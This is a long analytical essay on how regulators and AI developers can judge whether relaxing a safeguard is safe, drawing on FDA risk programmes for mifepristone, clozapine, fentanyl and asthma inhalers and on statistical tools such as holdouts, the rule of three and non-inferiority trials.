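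Studies that each test removing one safeguard can miss a large combined effect, especially when the safeguards back each other up. Suppose an AI system has three independent layers, each of which stops 90% of harmful requests. Of 1,000 harmful requests, one gets past all three. If the developer removes any one layer, 10 get through, so three separate studies would each find nine more misses. Removing all three layers would let all 1,000 through, which is 999 more misses rather than the 27 expected from adding up the three results.

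Changes can also offset each other, so the combined effect may be smaller than the sum. Either way, the evidence has to cover the combination people will use, not every possible one. The court listed six changes, which can be combined in 63 ways, but the FDA proposed only one of those combinations. A single study of that combination, or a careful argument that the changes do not interact, would have addressed the problem.

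An AI developer might raise a classifier's threshold in March, exempt a category of questions in May and shorten account monitoring in July, with reassuring test results each time. Each test should compare the new protections with the original ones as well as with the previous version.

### Cutting the reports and citing the silence

The court's other main criticism was about adverse-event reports. In 2016, the FDA ended prescribers' duty to report non-fatal events, reasoning that the drug's safety record had remained essentially unchanged after 15 years of reporting. The court replied that this record came from use under the old restrictions, and that the FDA had not considered whether loosening them was a reason to keep collecting the data.

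In 2021, the FDA used adverse-event reports to support removing the in-person dispensing requirement. It found five events in its database from the period when the requirement was not in force, and saw no apparent difference between periods with and without enforcement. The court held that the agency could not reasonably cut a source of data and then use the lack of reports to justify removing another safeguard.

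The FDA and Danco answered that the manufacturer still had to report serious events. The court considered this a weak substitute because prescribers, unlike Danco, deal with patients directly. Danco's data also contained the same cases as the FDA's database, so they provided no independent check.

Falling reports can be misleading because injuries can rise while the share that doctors report falls. Suppose 100 injuries occur in a year and doctors report 80% of them, so the regulator receives 80 reports. If a relaxation doubles the injuries to 200 but doctors report only 20% of them, the regulator receives 40.

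The FDA's 2021 comparison was better than that, because the period it examined began in 2020, well after the reporting duty had ended. Poor reporting in both parts of the period would make a real difference harder to detect, though it would not necessarily bias the comparison. Five events are also too few to rule out a modest increase.

The challengers also offered evidence that the database was incomplete. One of their doctors testified that a single provider had reported 1,530 adverse events for 2010, while the FDA's database had 664 from all providers. The two counts may not have used the same definition of an adverse event. The gap existed six years before the FDA cut the reporting duty, which suggests the database was already a poor measure of how often harm occurred. The Fifth Circuit noted the FDA's warning that the database cannot be used to calculate how common an event is.

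The FDA had also reviewed published studies of remote prescribing and described them as "not inconsistent with" its conclusion. It acknowledged that some were small, some lacked follow-up, and most studies of dispensing by mail also involved remote consultations. Danco argued that the studies supported the change. The court disagreed, noting that the FDA itself had said the studies did not on their own establish that dispensing by mail was safe.

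Several weak studies that find no problem are still better than none, and they could justify relaxing a safeguard if the possible harm were mild. But under the rule above, they support relaxing it only to the extent that they lower the upper bound on added harm.

An AI developer could repeat the reporting mistake without meaning to. It might keep conversation logs for less time to protect privacy, then cite a fall in detected misuse as a reason to loosen a classifier. Shorter retention may be a good idea, but the developer would have to allow for its effect on detection before drawing any conclusion from the fall.

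### The Supreme Court's ruling on standing

The Fifth Circuit's ruling never changed how patients could get mifepristone, because the Supreme Court had already paused the lower courts' orders during the appeals. In June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the doctors who sued lacked standing, which requires an actual or likely injury caused by the action they challenge. The doctors did not prescribe or use mifepristone, and the court found that their claimed injuries were too speculative and that moral or policy objections were not enough to give them standing.

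The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA had enough evidence. The Fifth Circuit's criticisms are therefore not binding, but the Court has not rejected them, and later judges have continued to rely on them.

### Challenges to the restrictions that remain

Other plaintiffs argued that the FDA had kept too many restrictions. Their evidence included the agency's own 2016 review, in which staff recommended dropping the patient agreement form. The reviewers said that serious risks were rare and well understood, and that the form duplicated the counselling doctors already gave. The commissioner asked for the form to stay, saying it would not interfere with access and would provide "additional assurance" that patients knew the risks. Some additional assurance may be enough to keep the form if restrictions stay by default, but probably not if they have to be necessary.

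The form also has unintended effects. Doctors sometimes prescribe mifepristone to treat a miscarriage, and those patients must still sign a statement that they have decided to end their pregnancy.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the challengers in Hawaii argued that the FDA had refused to examine relevant evidence. They cited leading medical associations' opposition to the REMS and a peer-reviewed study that they said showed no loss of safety after Canada removed its restrictions. In October 2025, the Hawaii court held that the 2023 decision was unlawful because the FDA had not considered some of the factors required by statute or adequately explained why it was keeping the restrictions.

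Ballou reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 and found that the FDA had chosen its evidence inconsistently. For most of its review, the agency considered only publications with "objective safety data", which excluded medical organisations' opinions and data on access to abortion. It then accepted a wider range of publications when considering whether a possible increase in prescribers justified keeping the patient form. An agency may have good reasons to exclude weak evidence, but it should apply the same standard to evidence for and against a restriction.

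A third court, a federal court in eastern Washington, disagreed in July 2025, holding that the FDA had considered the important issues and reached a reasonable conclusion. In their *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), the government's lawyers told the Hawaii judge that the Washington case raised the same legal issues about the same FDA decision. The Hawaii judge still ruled the other way, so courts have not settled how fully an agency must explain a decision to keep a restriction.

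The Hawaii and Virginia courts both sent the decision on mifepristone's REMS back to the FDA for reconsideration. Neither court found that the drug needs no REMS. In its *Order Declining to Retain Jurisdiction Pending Remand* (2026), the Hawaii court also declined to supervise what the agency does next.

### Where the cases stand in late 2026

In September 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and FDA Commissioner Martin Makary announced a new review of mifepristone in a letter to 22 state attorneys general. They acknowledged a "lack of adequate consideration underlying the prior REMS approvals" and cited recent studies that raised safety concerns. UCLA Law's *The Mifepristone Litigation and Federal Action Tracker*, which openly criticizes the restrictions, says that more than 260 researchers have denounced the methods of the report that prompted the review as flawed.

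Louisiana sued in October 2025 to restore the in-person dispensing requirement. It argued that the 2023 change undermined its abortion ban and cost it money, including $92,000 in Medicaid payments for two women who needed emergency care. In April 2026, a district judge found that the state had standing and was likely to win, but left the relaxed rule in place while the FDA completed its review. The main rulings appear in Danco Laboratories' *Appendix to Application to Stay the Judgment* (2026).

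On May 1, the Fifth Circuit suspended the 2023 change, relying on its earlier criticisms and the FDA's admission. It reasoned that an agency should not be able to keep an unlawful rule in force just by promising to review it. The Supreme Court blocked that order on May 14 for the rest of the appeal. In July, the FDA and the manufacturers urged the Fifth Circuit not to restore in-person dispensing, arguing that this would disrupt the review, according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. The FDA was therefore arguing to keep a relaxation in force after calling its original justification inadequate.

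Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reported that the judges questioned Louisiana's lawyer closely about standing at a hearing on September 9. They had apparently not ruled by November. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho are pursuing a separate challenge in Missouri. Florida and Texas have another, which a Texas judge paused in August until the FDA finished its review or December 1, whichever came first.

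In April, the FDA said it was still collecting data for a "well-controlled study" (BioSpace, *FDA probes abortion pill anew after court keeps mail access alive*). It has since told the Louisiana court that it expects to finish its safety review of mifepristone by March 2027 (Law360, *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*). For now, federal rules still let pharmacies mail the drug and still require the patient form and the certification of prescribers and pharmacies.

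## Finding out what a restriction prevents

Almost all the evidence about a safeguard comes from when it is on. Those data cannot directly show what would happen with it off, which is what anyone proposing to relax it needs to know. The FDA had this problem with mifepristone, because the drug's 15-year safety record came from patients treated under the old restrictions.

The quantity to estimate is the safeguard's incremental effect:

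incremental effect = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard

Both terms assume that all the other protections stay in place. Suppose misuse of a chatbot would cause 100 incidents a year with no protections, 10 if the developer only monitored accounts, and 8 if it also ran a classifier. The classifier's incremental effect is 2 incidents a year, even if it would have prevented 80 on its own. Its logs might contain thousands of blocked requests, but monitoring would have stopped most of the people who sent them.

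The estimate also has to include how people would react to the change. If a drug programme stops requiring blood tests, doctors might order them anyway, so the programme's incremental effect is smaller. Attackers might try more often once they hear that a developer has loosened a classifier, which makes the classifier's effect larger.

### Ways to estimate the effect

Researchers can compare places with different rules. Suppose injuries rise from 10 to 14 per 100,000 patients in a country that drops a restriction, and from 10 to 13 in a neighbouring country that keeps it. The best estimate is that the restriction prevents 1 injury per 100,000 patients, not 4, because something else seems to have raised injuries in both countries. This only works if injuries would have changed by the same amount in both countries had both kept the restriction.

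Periods when a rule isn't enforced can also help show what it prevents. A regulator may stop enforcing a restriction on a drug because a computer system has failed or because patients can't get to a clinic. The timing doesn't depend on the drug having become safer, so a before-and-after comparison is more credible than usual. But the cause of the suspension can also affect the results. During a pandemic, for example, sick people may avoid hospitals, and doctors will then diagnose fewer injuries.

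Researchers can compare patients who get a drug through the official programme with patients who get it outside. But a doctor who skips the paperwork may be careless, or may be a specialist who tests every patient and finds the paperwork useless. Researchers can match the two groups on age and diagnosis, but insurance records don't show how careful their doctors are.

A randomised holdout avoids this problem. The regulator or developer relaxes the safeguard for a small, randomly chosen group and keeps it for everyone else. With enough people, the two groups will differ little except in the safeguard. The FDA could have randomly exempted some clinics from the REMS for the antipsychotic clozapine while still advising them to test their patients' blood. It relied on other kinds of study instead, which left a large gap in the evidence.

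### Clozapine and its blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other antipsychotics have failed to control. In the trial that supported its approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine and 4% to an older drug. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, in which a patient has fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood. Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight infection, so patients can then die of infections they would normally survive.

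Clozapine can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. In Finland in the 1970s, before doctors routinely tested for this, the drug caused about 2.6 cases per 100 patient-years of treatment, and 7 of the 16 affected patients died. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it therefore required a weekly blood test before a pharmacy could dispense more. By 1997, about 3% of American cases were fatal.

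FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, describes an early attempt to estimate what would happen with fewer blood tests. In 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, had data on 96,821 American patients. They developed severe neutropenia at a rate of 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months, but only 0.7 between six months and two years. Novartis had no comparable patients who had stopped testing, so it used a model to project a rate of 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years if all testing ended after six months.

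Novartis also calculated a worst case, in which every patient with a milder fall in white blood cells went on to develop severe neutropenia. The rate would then have been 5.2. This calculation gives a rough ceiling on what the tests were preventing, using data collected while the restriction was still in force. The advisers recommended making tests optional after the first year of treatment. The FDA was more cautious. In 1998 it reduced testing to every two weeks after six months, and in 2005 to every four weeks after a year.

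By 2015, six companies were running separate clozapine registries. The FDA merged them into one Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Doctors and pharmacies had to get certified, doctors had to enrol patients and report their blood counts, and pharmacists had to get authorisation before dispensing. According to a set of FDA staff slides, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024), the programme "has never been fully implemented".

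| Starting | What the FDA enforced |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Nothing, because of problems with the new website |
| May 2016 | Patient enrolment, and an acceptable blood count on file or a doctor's reason for continuing |
| February 2019 | The same, plus certification of doctors and pharmacies |
| March 2020 | The same, but doctors could skip tests for compelling reasons during the pandemic |
| November 2021 | Nothing, because of problems with a replacement system |

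The FDA never enforced the rule that a patient's latest blood count had to be recent. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing it would have left 52% of patients without the drug. Many of them might have lost it only because nobody had entered their result.

### What the studies measured

In September 2023 the FDA announced a full re-evaluation of the programme, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine*. The most reliable estimate of the risk of severe neutropenia came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose health system has nearly complete blood results for its patients. Researchers followed 6,488 people who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023. About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 0.7%).

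The VA researchers found 32 cases during patients' first course of treatment. They excluded probable laboratory errors and cases involving cancer or chemotherapy, which left 25. Twelve of the 25 occurred in the first three months and four in the next three, but five occurred after more than two years. Neutropenia caused or probably caused two deaths.

These patients were 89% male, with an average age of 50. About 70% of them had at least 21 blood tests in their first six months, when the label called for about 26. The study therefore gives a good estimate of the risk with frequent testing, but not without it.

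A group at Brigham and Women's Hospital used insurance records to compare clozapine with olanzapine, a similar drug without a blood-test programme. They matched 16,873 new users of each drug on 101 characteristics. In the first six months, the rate of hospital admission primarily for neutropenia was 2.2 per 1,000 patient-years on clozapine and 0.2 on olanzapine. This is strong evidence that clozapine is still more dangerous in this respect, although the size of the difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval for the ratio from 1.6 to 94. However, the decision was about the blood-test programme, and a comparison of two drugs doesn't measure how much harm the programme prevents.

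The FDA's Sentinel system, which analyses records from many insurers, came closer to showing what the restriction prevented because its data covered periods with different rules. The researchers counted blood tests in the first six months of treatment, when patients should have had about four a month.

| | 2010 to September 2015 | October 2015 to 2019 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses of treatment | 81,656 | 83,877 | 41,487 |
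| No test found in the first six months | 15.8% | 20.1% | 21.9% |
| Median tests per month | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

(The medians cover patients with at least one test and no clozapine in the previous six months.)

Testing declined only slightly as enforcement loosened, which suggests that most doctors were not testing just because a pharmacist would check. But the comparison is weak. The periods don't line up with the changes in enforcement, and the older registries were in force during the first period. The mix of patients also changed, as the share of treatment courses paid for by Medicare fell from 87% to 52% and then rose to 64%. Insurance records also miss tests that a hospital includes in a single bill for a whole stay.

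The last period ended in April 2023 according to the FDA briefing, but in October 2021 according to the slides from Farchione and colleagues. If the slides are right, the data include nothing from the years when the FDA enforced none of the rules.

During the pandemic, some clinics stretched monthly tests for clozapine patients to every three months. Welter's *FDA advisors recommend rescinding clozapine REMS* quotes Jesse Upton, a VA pharmacist, as saying that studies from this period found no increase in severe neutropenia among stable patients tested every 28 days. That supports fewer tests for people who have taken the drug for years, but it provides little evidence about new patients, who face the greatest danger.

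The programme's own reports were worse evidence. Forms submitted by doctors showed that about 96% of patients were having the recommended tests, but doctors who fill in the forms are probably the ones who test. The number of patients with a result indicating severe neutropenia jumped from 176 in one reporting period to 5,467 in the next. Many of these results were errors, apparently because staff had typed 8 instead of 8,000 for a healthy count. The manufacturers obtained information about the outcome for only seven of 709 patients whom doctors reported as harmed by neutropenia.

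The FDA did have a possible comparison group. From 2023, an estimated 65% to 75% of patients received a REMS authorisation in a given month, so at least a quarter were getting the drug without one. If researchers had linked the REMS registry to medical records, they could have compared testing and deaths inside and outside the programme. But the FDA couldn't tell which patients in its insurance studies had doctors who took part in the programme.

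### The effect of testing and the effect of the programme

The FDA had good evidence that blood tests save lives, but this did not show that the REMS saved lives, because the programme could do so only by causing tests that would not otherwise have happened.

Suppose 10,000 people start clozapine. At the Finnish rates, with no testing, about 130 would develop severe neutropenia in the first six months and 57 would die. An older American study found that about 0.8% of patients who were tested regularly developed it within a year. If 3% of those cases were fatal, two or three of the 10,000 would die. By this rough calculation, testing would save about 55 lives. That estimate is probably too high, because doctors now treat infections in these patients much better than they did in the 1970s.

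If 5% of patients would go untested without the REMS and everyone would be tested with it, the programme would save about 3 of those 55 lives. If 40% would go untested, it would save 22. The FDA's studies did not establish which figure was closer, and the agency acknowledged that "we do not know the impact that the REMS has" on doctors' testing.

It relied instead on indirect evidence. Doctors know more about neutropenia than they did in 1989, treatment guidelines cover it, and the studies found very few deaths even though many patients had too few tests. Under the FDA's draft logic model, good outcomes despite a missed target suggest that a restriction may be unnecessary. But the insurance studies could have missed deaths that occurred before a patient reached hospital, and the VA's two deaths occurred in a system with unusually thorough testing.

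### Refused refills and lost treatment

The evidence that the REMS did harm was also incomplete. Dozens of patients and carers told the advisers about relapses and self-harm after pharmacies refused refills, often when the patient had completed the blood test. Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine REMS* also reports that in surveys since November 2021, 66% of prescribers had trouble getting the drug for patients. People who testify at a hearing are not a representative sample, so their testimony can establish that refusals caused serious harm but not how often.

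The Brigham group surveyed a random sample of doctors who prescribed clozapine and received 196 replies. Sixty per cent agreed that the safe-use requirements had often delayed treatment. Yet about two-thirds thought the benefits of certification and of the blood-testing requirements outweighed the drawbacks. The survey left out doctors who had stopped prescribing clozapine or never started, and they may well have had a lower opinion of the programme.

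About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million have treatment-resistant schizophrenia. The REMS was only one reason for this gap. Clozapine can also inflame the heart and cause seizures, some patients refuse needles, and many doctors have little experience with it.

The briefing originally said that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a list of corrections, the FDA (2024) replaced that claim with a count of patients who had obtained clozapine through exceptions that let pharmacists dispense it when not every condition had been met. The count was 64,208 over two reporting periods, and some of those patients might have completed the paperwork if they had had to.

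In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those taking clozapine made a serious attempt or needed hospital care to prevent one within two years, compared with 32% of those taking olanzapine. If removing the REMS gave clozapine to 1,000 more such patients who would otherwise take olanzapine, about 80 fewer would have one of these crises within two years. Weighed against the rough figures above, that benefit makes a good case for removal even without a precise estimate of the programme's incremental effect. The case would be weaker if few new patients started clozapine after removal, or if many doctors stopped testing.

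### The vote and the removal

On November 19, 2024, the FDA asked two advisory committees whether two parts of the programme were "necessary to ensure safe use": the requirement for doctors to document blood counts and pharmacies to verify them, and compulsory education for doctors. For each part, the members voted 14 to 1 that it was not necessary, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024).

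The wording favoured removal because nobody could show the programme was necessary. If the FDA had asked whether anyone had shown that patients would be equally safe without it, the same evidence might have produced more dissent.

Members in the majority argued that the REMS blocked access without adding much safety, and that doctors already manage other drugs with comparable risks without such a programme. Most expected doctors to keep testing. Some accepted that a few patients would go untested but thought those patients would usually still be better off on clozapine. The acting chair, James Floyd, said it was uncertain how far testing itself prevents mild neutropenia from becoming dangerous (FDA, 2024). FDA staff, however, had concluded that testing clearly reduced deaths.

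Walter Dunn, a psychiatrist, cast the only dissenting vote on both questions. Dunn was about to vote no on the first question, but changed course when Floyd mentioned the option of keeping documentation for only the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. Dunn still wanted doctors and pharmacies to be able to waive the test easily if it became a barrier to treatment. On the second question, Dunn wanted to keep an educational requirement, like the one for the antidepressant esketamine, because clozapine is harder to manage than most antipsychotics.

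The data gave some support to Dunn's proposal. New patients faced the greatest risk, and their testing fell furthest short of the label, so a pharmacy check was most likely to help for them. Two other members, Gopal Vyas and Jacob Ballon, said they had considered a partial programme, but the discussion and testimony persuaded them to reject it. A partial programme would also have kept much of the bureaucracy. Cynthia LaCivita of the FDA explained that compulsory training for doctors also requires certified pharmacies, because somebody has to check that the doctors have completed it.

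The FDA announced in February 2025 that it would end the clozapine REMS, and the removal took effect on June 13. Patients, doctors and pharmacies no longer had to enrol, and pharmacists no longer had to check blood counts. The FDA (2025) kept the boxed warning, added a new Medication Guide for patients and still recommended blood tests on the same schedule: weekly for six months, every two weeks until the end of the first year, and monthly after that. It argued that the label was now enough to manage the danger, not that clozapine had become safer. The FDA based this claim about what the REMS added to the label on judgement rather than direct measurement.

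### Assessments that could not answer the question

Programmes for drugs other than clozapine had similar problems. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a 2013 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined manufacturers' assessments of 49 REMS. Nearly half of the assessments lacked some of the information the FDA had requested, and ten were late. The FDA judged that only seven of the programmes were meeting all their goals.

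The inspector general also concluded that the FDA had no reliable method for assessing whether a REMS worked. This is more serious than missing paperwork, because a REMS can meet all its goals without preventing any injuries. The FDA could ask companies for specific information about effectiveness but could not require it, so companies had little reason to look for results that might be awkward for them.

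A programme for fast-acting fentanyl shows what can go wrong. Patients absorb these products through the lining of the mouth or nose. The products are only for people with cancer who already take strong opioids every day, because the same dose can stop the breathing of someone without that tolerance. The programme, a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), began in 2011 and relied on training, agreements and enrolment.

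*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*, published in *JAMA* in 2019, drew on FDA files. Five years into the programme, insurance records indicated that between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients, depending on the product, were not opioid-tolerant. In a survey a year earlier, about a third of prescribers had said they gave the products to patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer. The files contained no report that the programme had removed any prescriber for this.

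The FDA concluded in its five-year review that the programme was not meeting its overall goal (Medical Xpress, 2019). Caleb Alexander, one of the researchers, criticised the agency and the manufacturers for relying too heavily on surveys. Surveys can show whether doctors know a rule, but the insurance records were much better evidence of whether they followed it.

A separate before-and-after study found that prescriptions to Medicare patients fell during the programme's first year but had nearly returned to their earlier level by the end of 2014, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*. If the researchers had stopped after a year, they might have called the programme a success. Evaluators could make the same mistake with an AI classifier that works well until attackers learn to get around it.

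The programme's poor results did not justify dropping the fentanyl restrictions. It was failing to protect patients from a drug that could kill them, and they still needed that protection. Brennan's *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* (2019) describes how the FDA tightened the programme in March 2019 by requiring prescribers to document each patient's opioid tolerance.

The FDA had better evidence that a programme was adding little in the case of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), a group of anaemia drugs. ESAs make the body produce more red blood cells, but in some cancer patients they can speed up tumour growth and shorten life. In 2010 the FDA imposed a REMS on their use during chemotherapy. By then, new label warnings and Medicare's 2007 decision to restrict payment had reduced prescribing. The FDA later examined prescribing over the whole period and found that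 most of the fall had followed those earlier measures and that the REMS had made little further difference. It ended the programme in April 2017.

This is close to a direct estimate of the REMS's incremental effect, because the FDA added it after the other protections and could see what changed. However, the study measured prescribing, not tumour growth or deaths, and could not rule out that the REMS was preventing prescribing from rising again.

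### The same designs for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss doses of prescription drugs because a few users might be planning an overdose. The refusals also affect carers checking a label and patients who have missed a pill. A developer deciding whether to lift the restriction could adapt each of the designs.

| Design | Version for the dose restriction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
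| Different places | Lift it in one country and compare poisonings there with a similar country | The effect may be too small to detect in national figures |
| Suspended enforcement | Study conversations during an outage of the classifier | Few users would know about the outage, so they would not have changed their behaviour |
| Users outside the restriction | Study verified nurses who already have access | Nurses may use the information more safely than other people |
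| Randomised holdout | Lift it for 1% of adult accounts, chosen at random | Some users may come to harm, and the developer may never find out |
| Silent parallel running | Let a looser classifier score the same requests without acting on its decisions | It cannot show what users would have asked next |

In silent parallel running, a developer runs two classifiers on the same request. The live one decides whether to block it, while the looser one only records what it would have done. Reviewers then read the requests on which the two disagree. Medicine has no close equivalent, because a doctor cannot treat a patient and also see what would have happened without the treatment.

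In the earlier biology example, the strict and loose settings disagreed on 8,999 requests a day, of which only 8 were harmful. Reviewers could ignore the requests on which the settings agreed, but they would have to read most of the 8,999. If they read a random tenth of them, they would have about a 43% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

The method measures the change in misses and false alarms on real traffic without giving anyone a riskier answer, but it does not measure harm. A user might have asked ten more questions if answered, or lost interest. Other people never ask because they expect a refusal, and they would appear in the data only after the developer relaxed the safeguard.

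A randomised holdout can capture some of these reactions. The developer should assign whole accounts to each group, because a user who sometimes gets an answer and sometimes a refusal will keep trying. The experiment is easiest to defend when the developer doesn't know which setting is better for users, the possible harm is limited, and someone independent can stop it. For the dose restriction, an ethics board would probably want to exclude anyone who had shown signs of distress. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the people the restriction is mainly meant to protect.

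For catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, a holdout would be unethical. The potential victims are outside the experiment and have not agreed to it, and one bad outcome could be the disaster that the safeguard exists to prevent. A holdout would also be easy to exploit. If 1% of accounts had looser safeguards, an attacker who opened 100 accounts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one with looser safeguards.

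Comparing countries would fail for similar reasons, since a pathogen released in one could spread to the other. A developer could study an accidental outage of the safeguard, but a few hours without an attack would provide almost no evidence about a rare danger. Studying trusted biologists is more acceptable and can show how much legitimate work the safeguard obstructs, but not what a malicious novice would do with the same access.

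That leaves silent parallel running, combined with a ceiling like the one Novartis calculated. If the developer assumes that every harmful request the looser classifier would have let through would have contributed to an attack, 8 such requests a day gives a ceiling of about 2,900 a year, which is far too high to justify relaxing protection against a catastrophe. To lower the ceiling, the developer would need to know whether the model's answers would help an attacker. It can test this in a closed setting without sending the answers to the people who asked.

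## How much data it takes to rule out a rare harm

Suppose a developer lifts the chatbot's dose restriction for 10,000 randomly chosen adults, follows them for a year and finds that none of them took an overdose. Even if lifting the restriction caused one overdose a year for every 5,000 users, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing none in a group of that size. Among 50 million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 overdoses a year.

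### The rule of three

If each user independently has a probability p of coming to harm, the probability that all n users escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is simple:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Observing 10,000 users without an overdose rules out overdose rates above about 3 in 10,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 users without an overdose.

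The rule assumes that reviewers catch every harm. If they catch only a fraction d, the bound becomes 3 / (d × n).

| Rate to rule out | Clean users needed if reviewers catch every harm | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 6,000,000 |

When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A one-week test on 300,000 people would miss a harm that takes six months to develop, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

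A test on 300 users that finds no harm gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 even if the change is harmless, so the bound is not an estimate of the danger. Drug companies face this problem when doctors report a side effect that never appeared in the trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies following regulatory guidance classify the side effect's frequency with the rule of three instead of dividing reports by patients. If the trials were small, this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

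A study is still useful if it finds a single case. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n with one case and about 6.3/n with two. A developer hoping for zero cases may be tempted to explain one away, so it should define what counts as a case before the study begins.

### Why users are the unit

The n in these formulas has to count independent chances for harm to occur. Suppose 3,000 users send 100 messages each. That makes 300,000 messages, but someone planning an overdose may ask about it many times, while most people never ask at all. Once reviewers have read a few of a user's messages, the rest tell them little that is new. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

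effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the number of messages, m is the number per user and r is the correlation between messages from the same user. If r is 0.5, the 300,000 messages are worth only about 5,900 independent ones. If r is 1, they are worth 3,000, so a clean record rules out rates above 1 in 1,000, and not 1 in 100,000 as the message count would suggest.

Even users are not always independent. One person can open many accounts, and a jailbreak that someone posts on a forum can reach thousands of people in a day.

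### Non-inferiority

The rule of three works best for harms that would otherwise never happen. Some people take overdoses whatever a chatbot tells them, so a large study will find cases even if relaxing the safeguard is harmless. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, included a comparison group for this reason. The researchers calculated that finding no liver injuries in 1,250 patients would rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000, but they expected some injuries regardless of the drug.

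An ordinary statistical comparison assumes that two groups do not differ and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, which data from small studies rarely do. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean that a change is harmless or that the study was too small to detect the harm. In *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline, bupropion and nicotine*, Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) set out to resolve this ambiguity for drugs that help people stop smoking.

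A non-inferiority study reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the change increases harm by at least a fixed margin, and the data have to contradict that. If p₀ is the rate of harm with the safeguard, p₁ is the rate after relaxing it and Δ is the non-inferiority margin, then:

- the starting assumption is p₁ − p₀ ≥ Δ
- the developer tries to show that p₁ − p₀ < Δ

The study passes if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below Δ. A study that is too small will probably fail and the safeguard will stay, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to relax it.

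Assuming that the change really makes no difference, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

Here p is the usual rate of harm. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted chance of passing a change that raises harm by the full margin, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance (a one-sided 5% test). The value of z₂ depends on the study's power, which is the chance that a harmless change will pass, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

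Suppose 1 in 10,000 users takes an overdose each year and the margin is an extra 0.5 in 10,000. Then (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.185, 2p(1 − p) is about 0.0002 and Δ² is 0.0000000025, so the study needs about 495,000 users per group.

Each group would have about 50 overdoses on average. If the group with the restriction had exactly 50, the change would pass with up to 57 in the other group. If the change truly raised overdoses by half the margin the developer had said it would accept, it would pass only about a third of the time. To give such a change an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 2.2 million users per group.

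The margin is the most important choice, and even a small one can allow many overdoses. Among 50 million users, a margin of 0.5 in 10,000 allows 2,500 extra overdoses a year. The developer should derive the margin from the break-even number of incidents, which is the most that the benefits of lifting the restriction would justify. If that number is 500 extra overdoses a year, the margin has to be 0.1 in 10,000. That is one-fifth of the original margin, so the study needs 25 times as many users, or about 12.4 million per group.

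The study itself can also do harm. If lifting the restriction raised the rate by the full original margin, about 25 more people in the smaller study would take overdoses.

### Asthma inhalers and the doubling margin

The FDA has used large non-inferiority trials to decide whether to drop a boxed warning about long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs), inhaled drugs that relax the muscles around the airways. Stempel (2016) describes an earlier trial in which 13 patients taking the LABA salmeterol died of asthma, compared with 3 taking a placebo. When that trial began, only 47% of the patients were using inhaled steroids, which treat the underlying inflammation. The FDA required a boxed warning on every product containing a LABA, but it was still unclear whether the drugs were dangerous for patients who also took a steroid.

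The FDA required the manufacturers to compare a steroid plus a LABA with a steroid alone for 26 weeks. The main outcome was a serious asthma event, meaning a hospital stay, the insertion of a breathing tube or death. For adults and adolescents, the trials had to rule out a doubling of the risk.

When the margin is a ratio, the required number of cases depends on the ratio and not on how rare the harm is:

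cases needed in both groups together = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (ln M)²

M is the margin, so M = 2 for a doubling. The LABA trials used a stricter 2.5% test and 90% power, so z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 1.282.

| Increase to rule out | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 170% (M = 2.7) | 43 |
| 100% (M = 2) | 87 |
| 50% (M = 1.5) | 256 |
| 20% (M = 1.2) | 1,264 |
| 10% (M = 1.1) | 4,627 |

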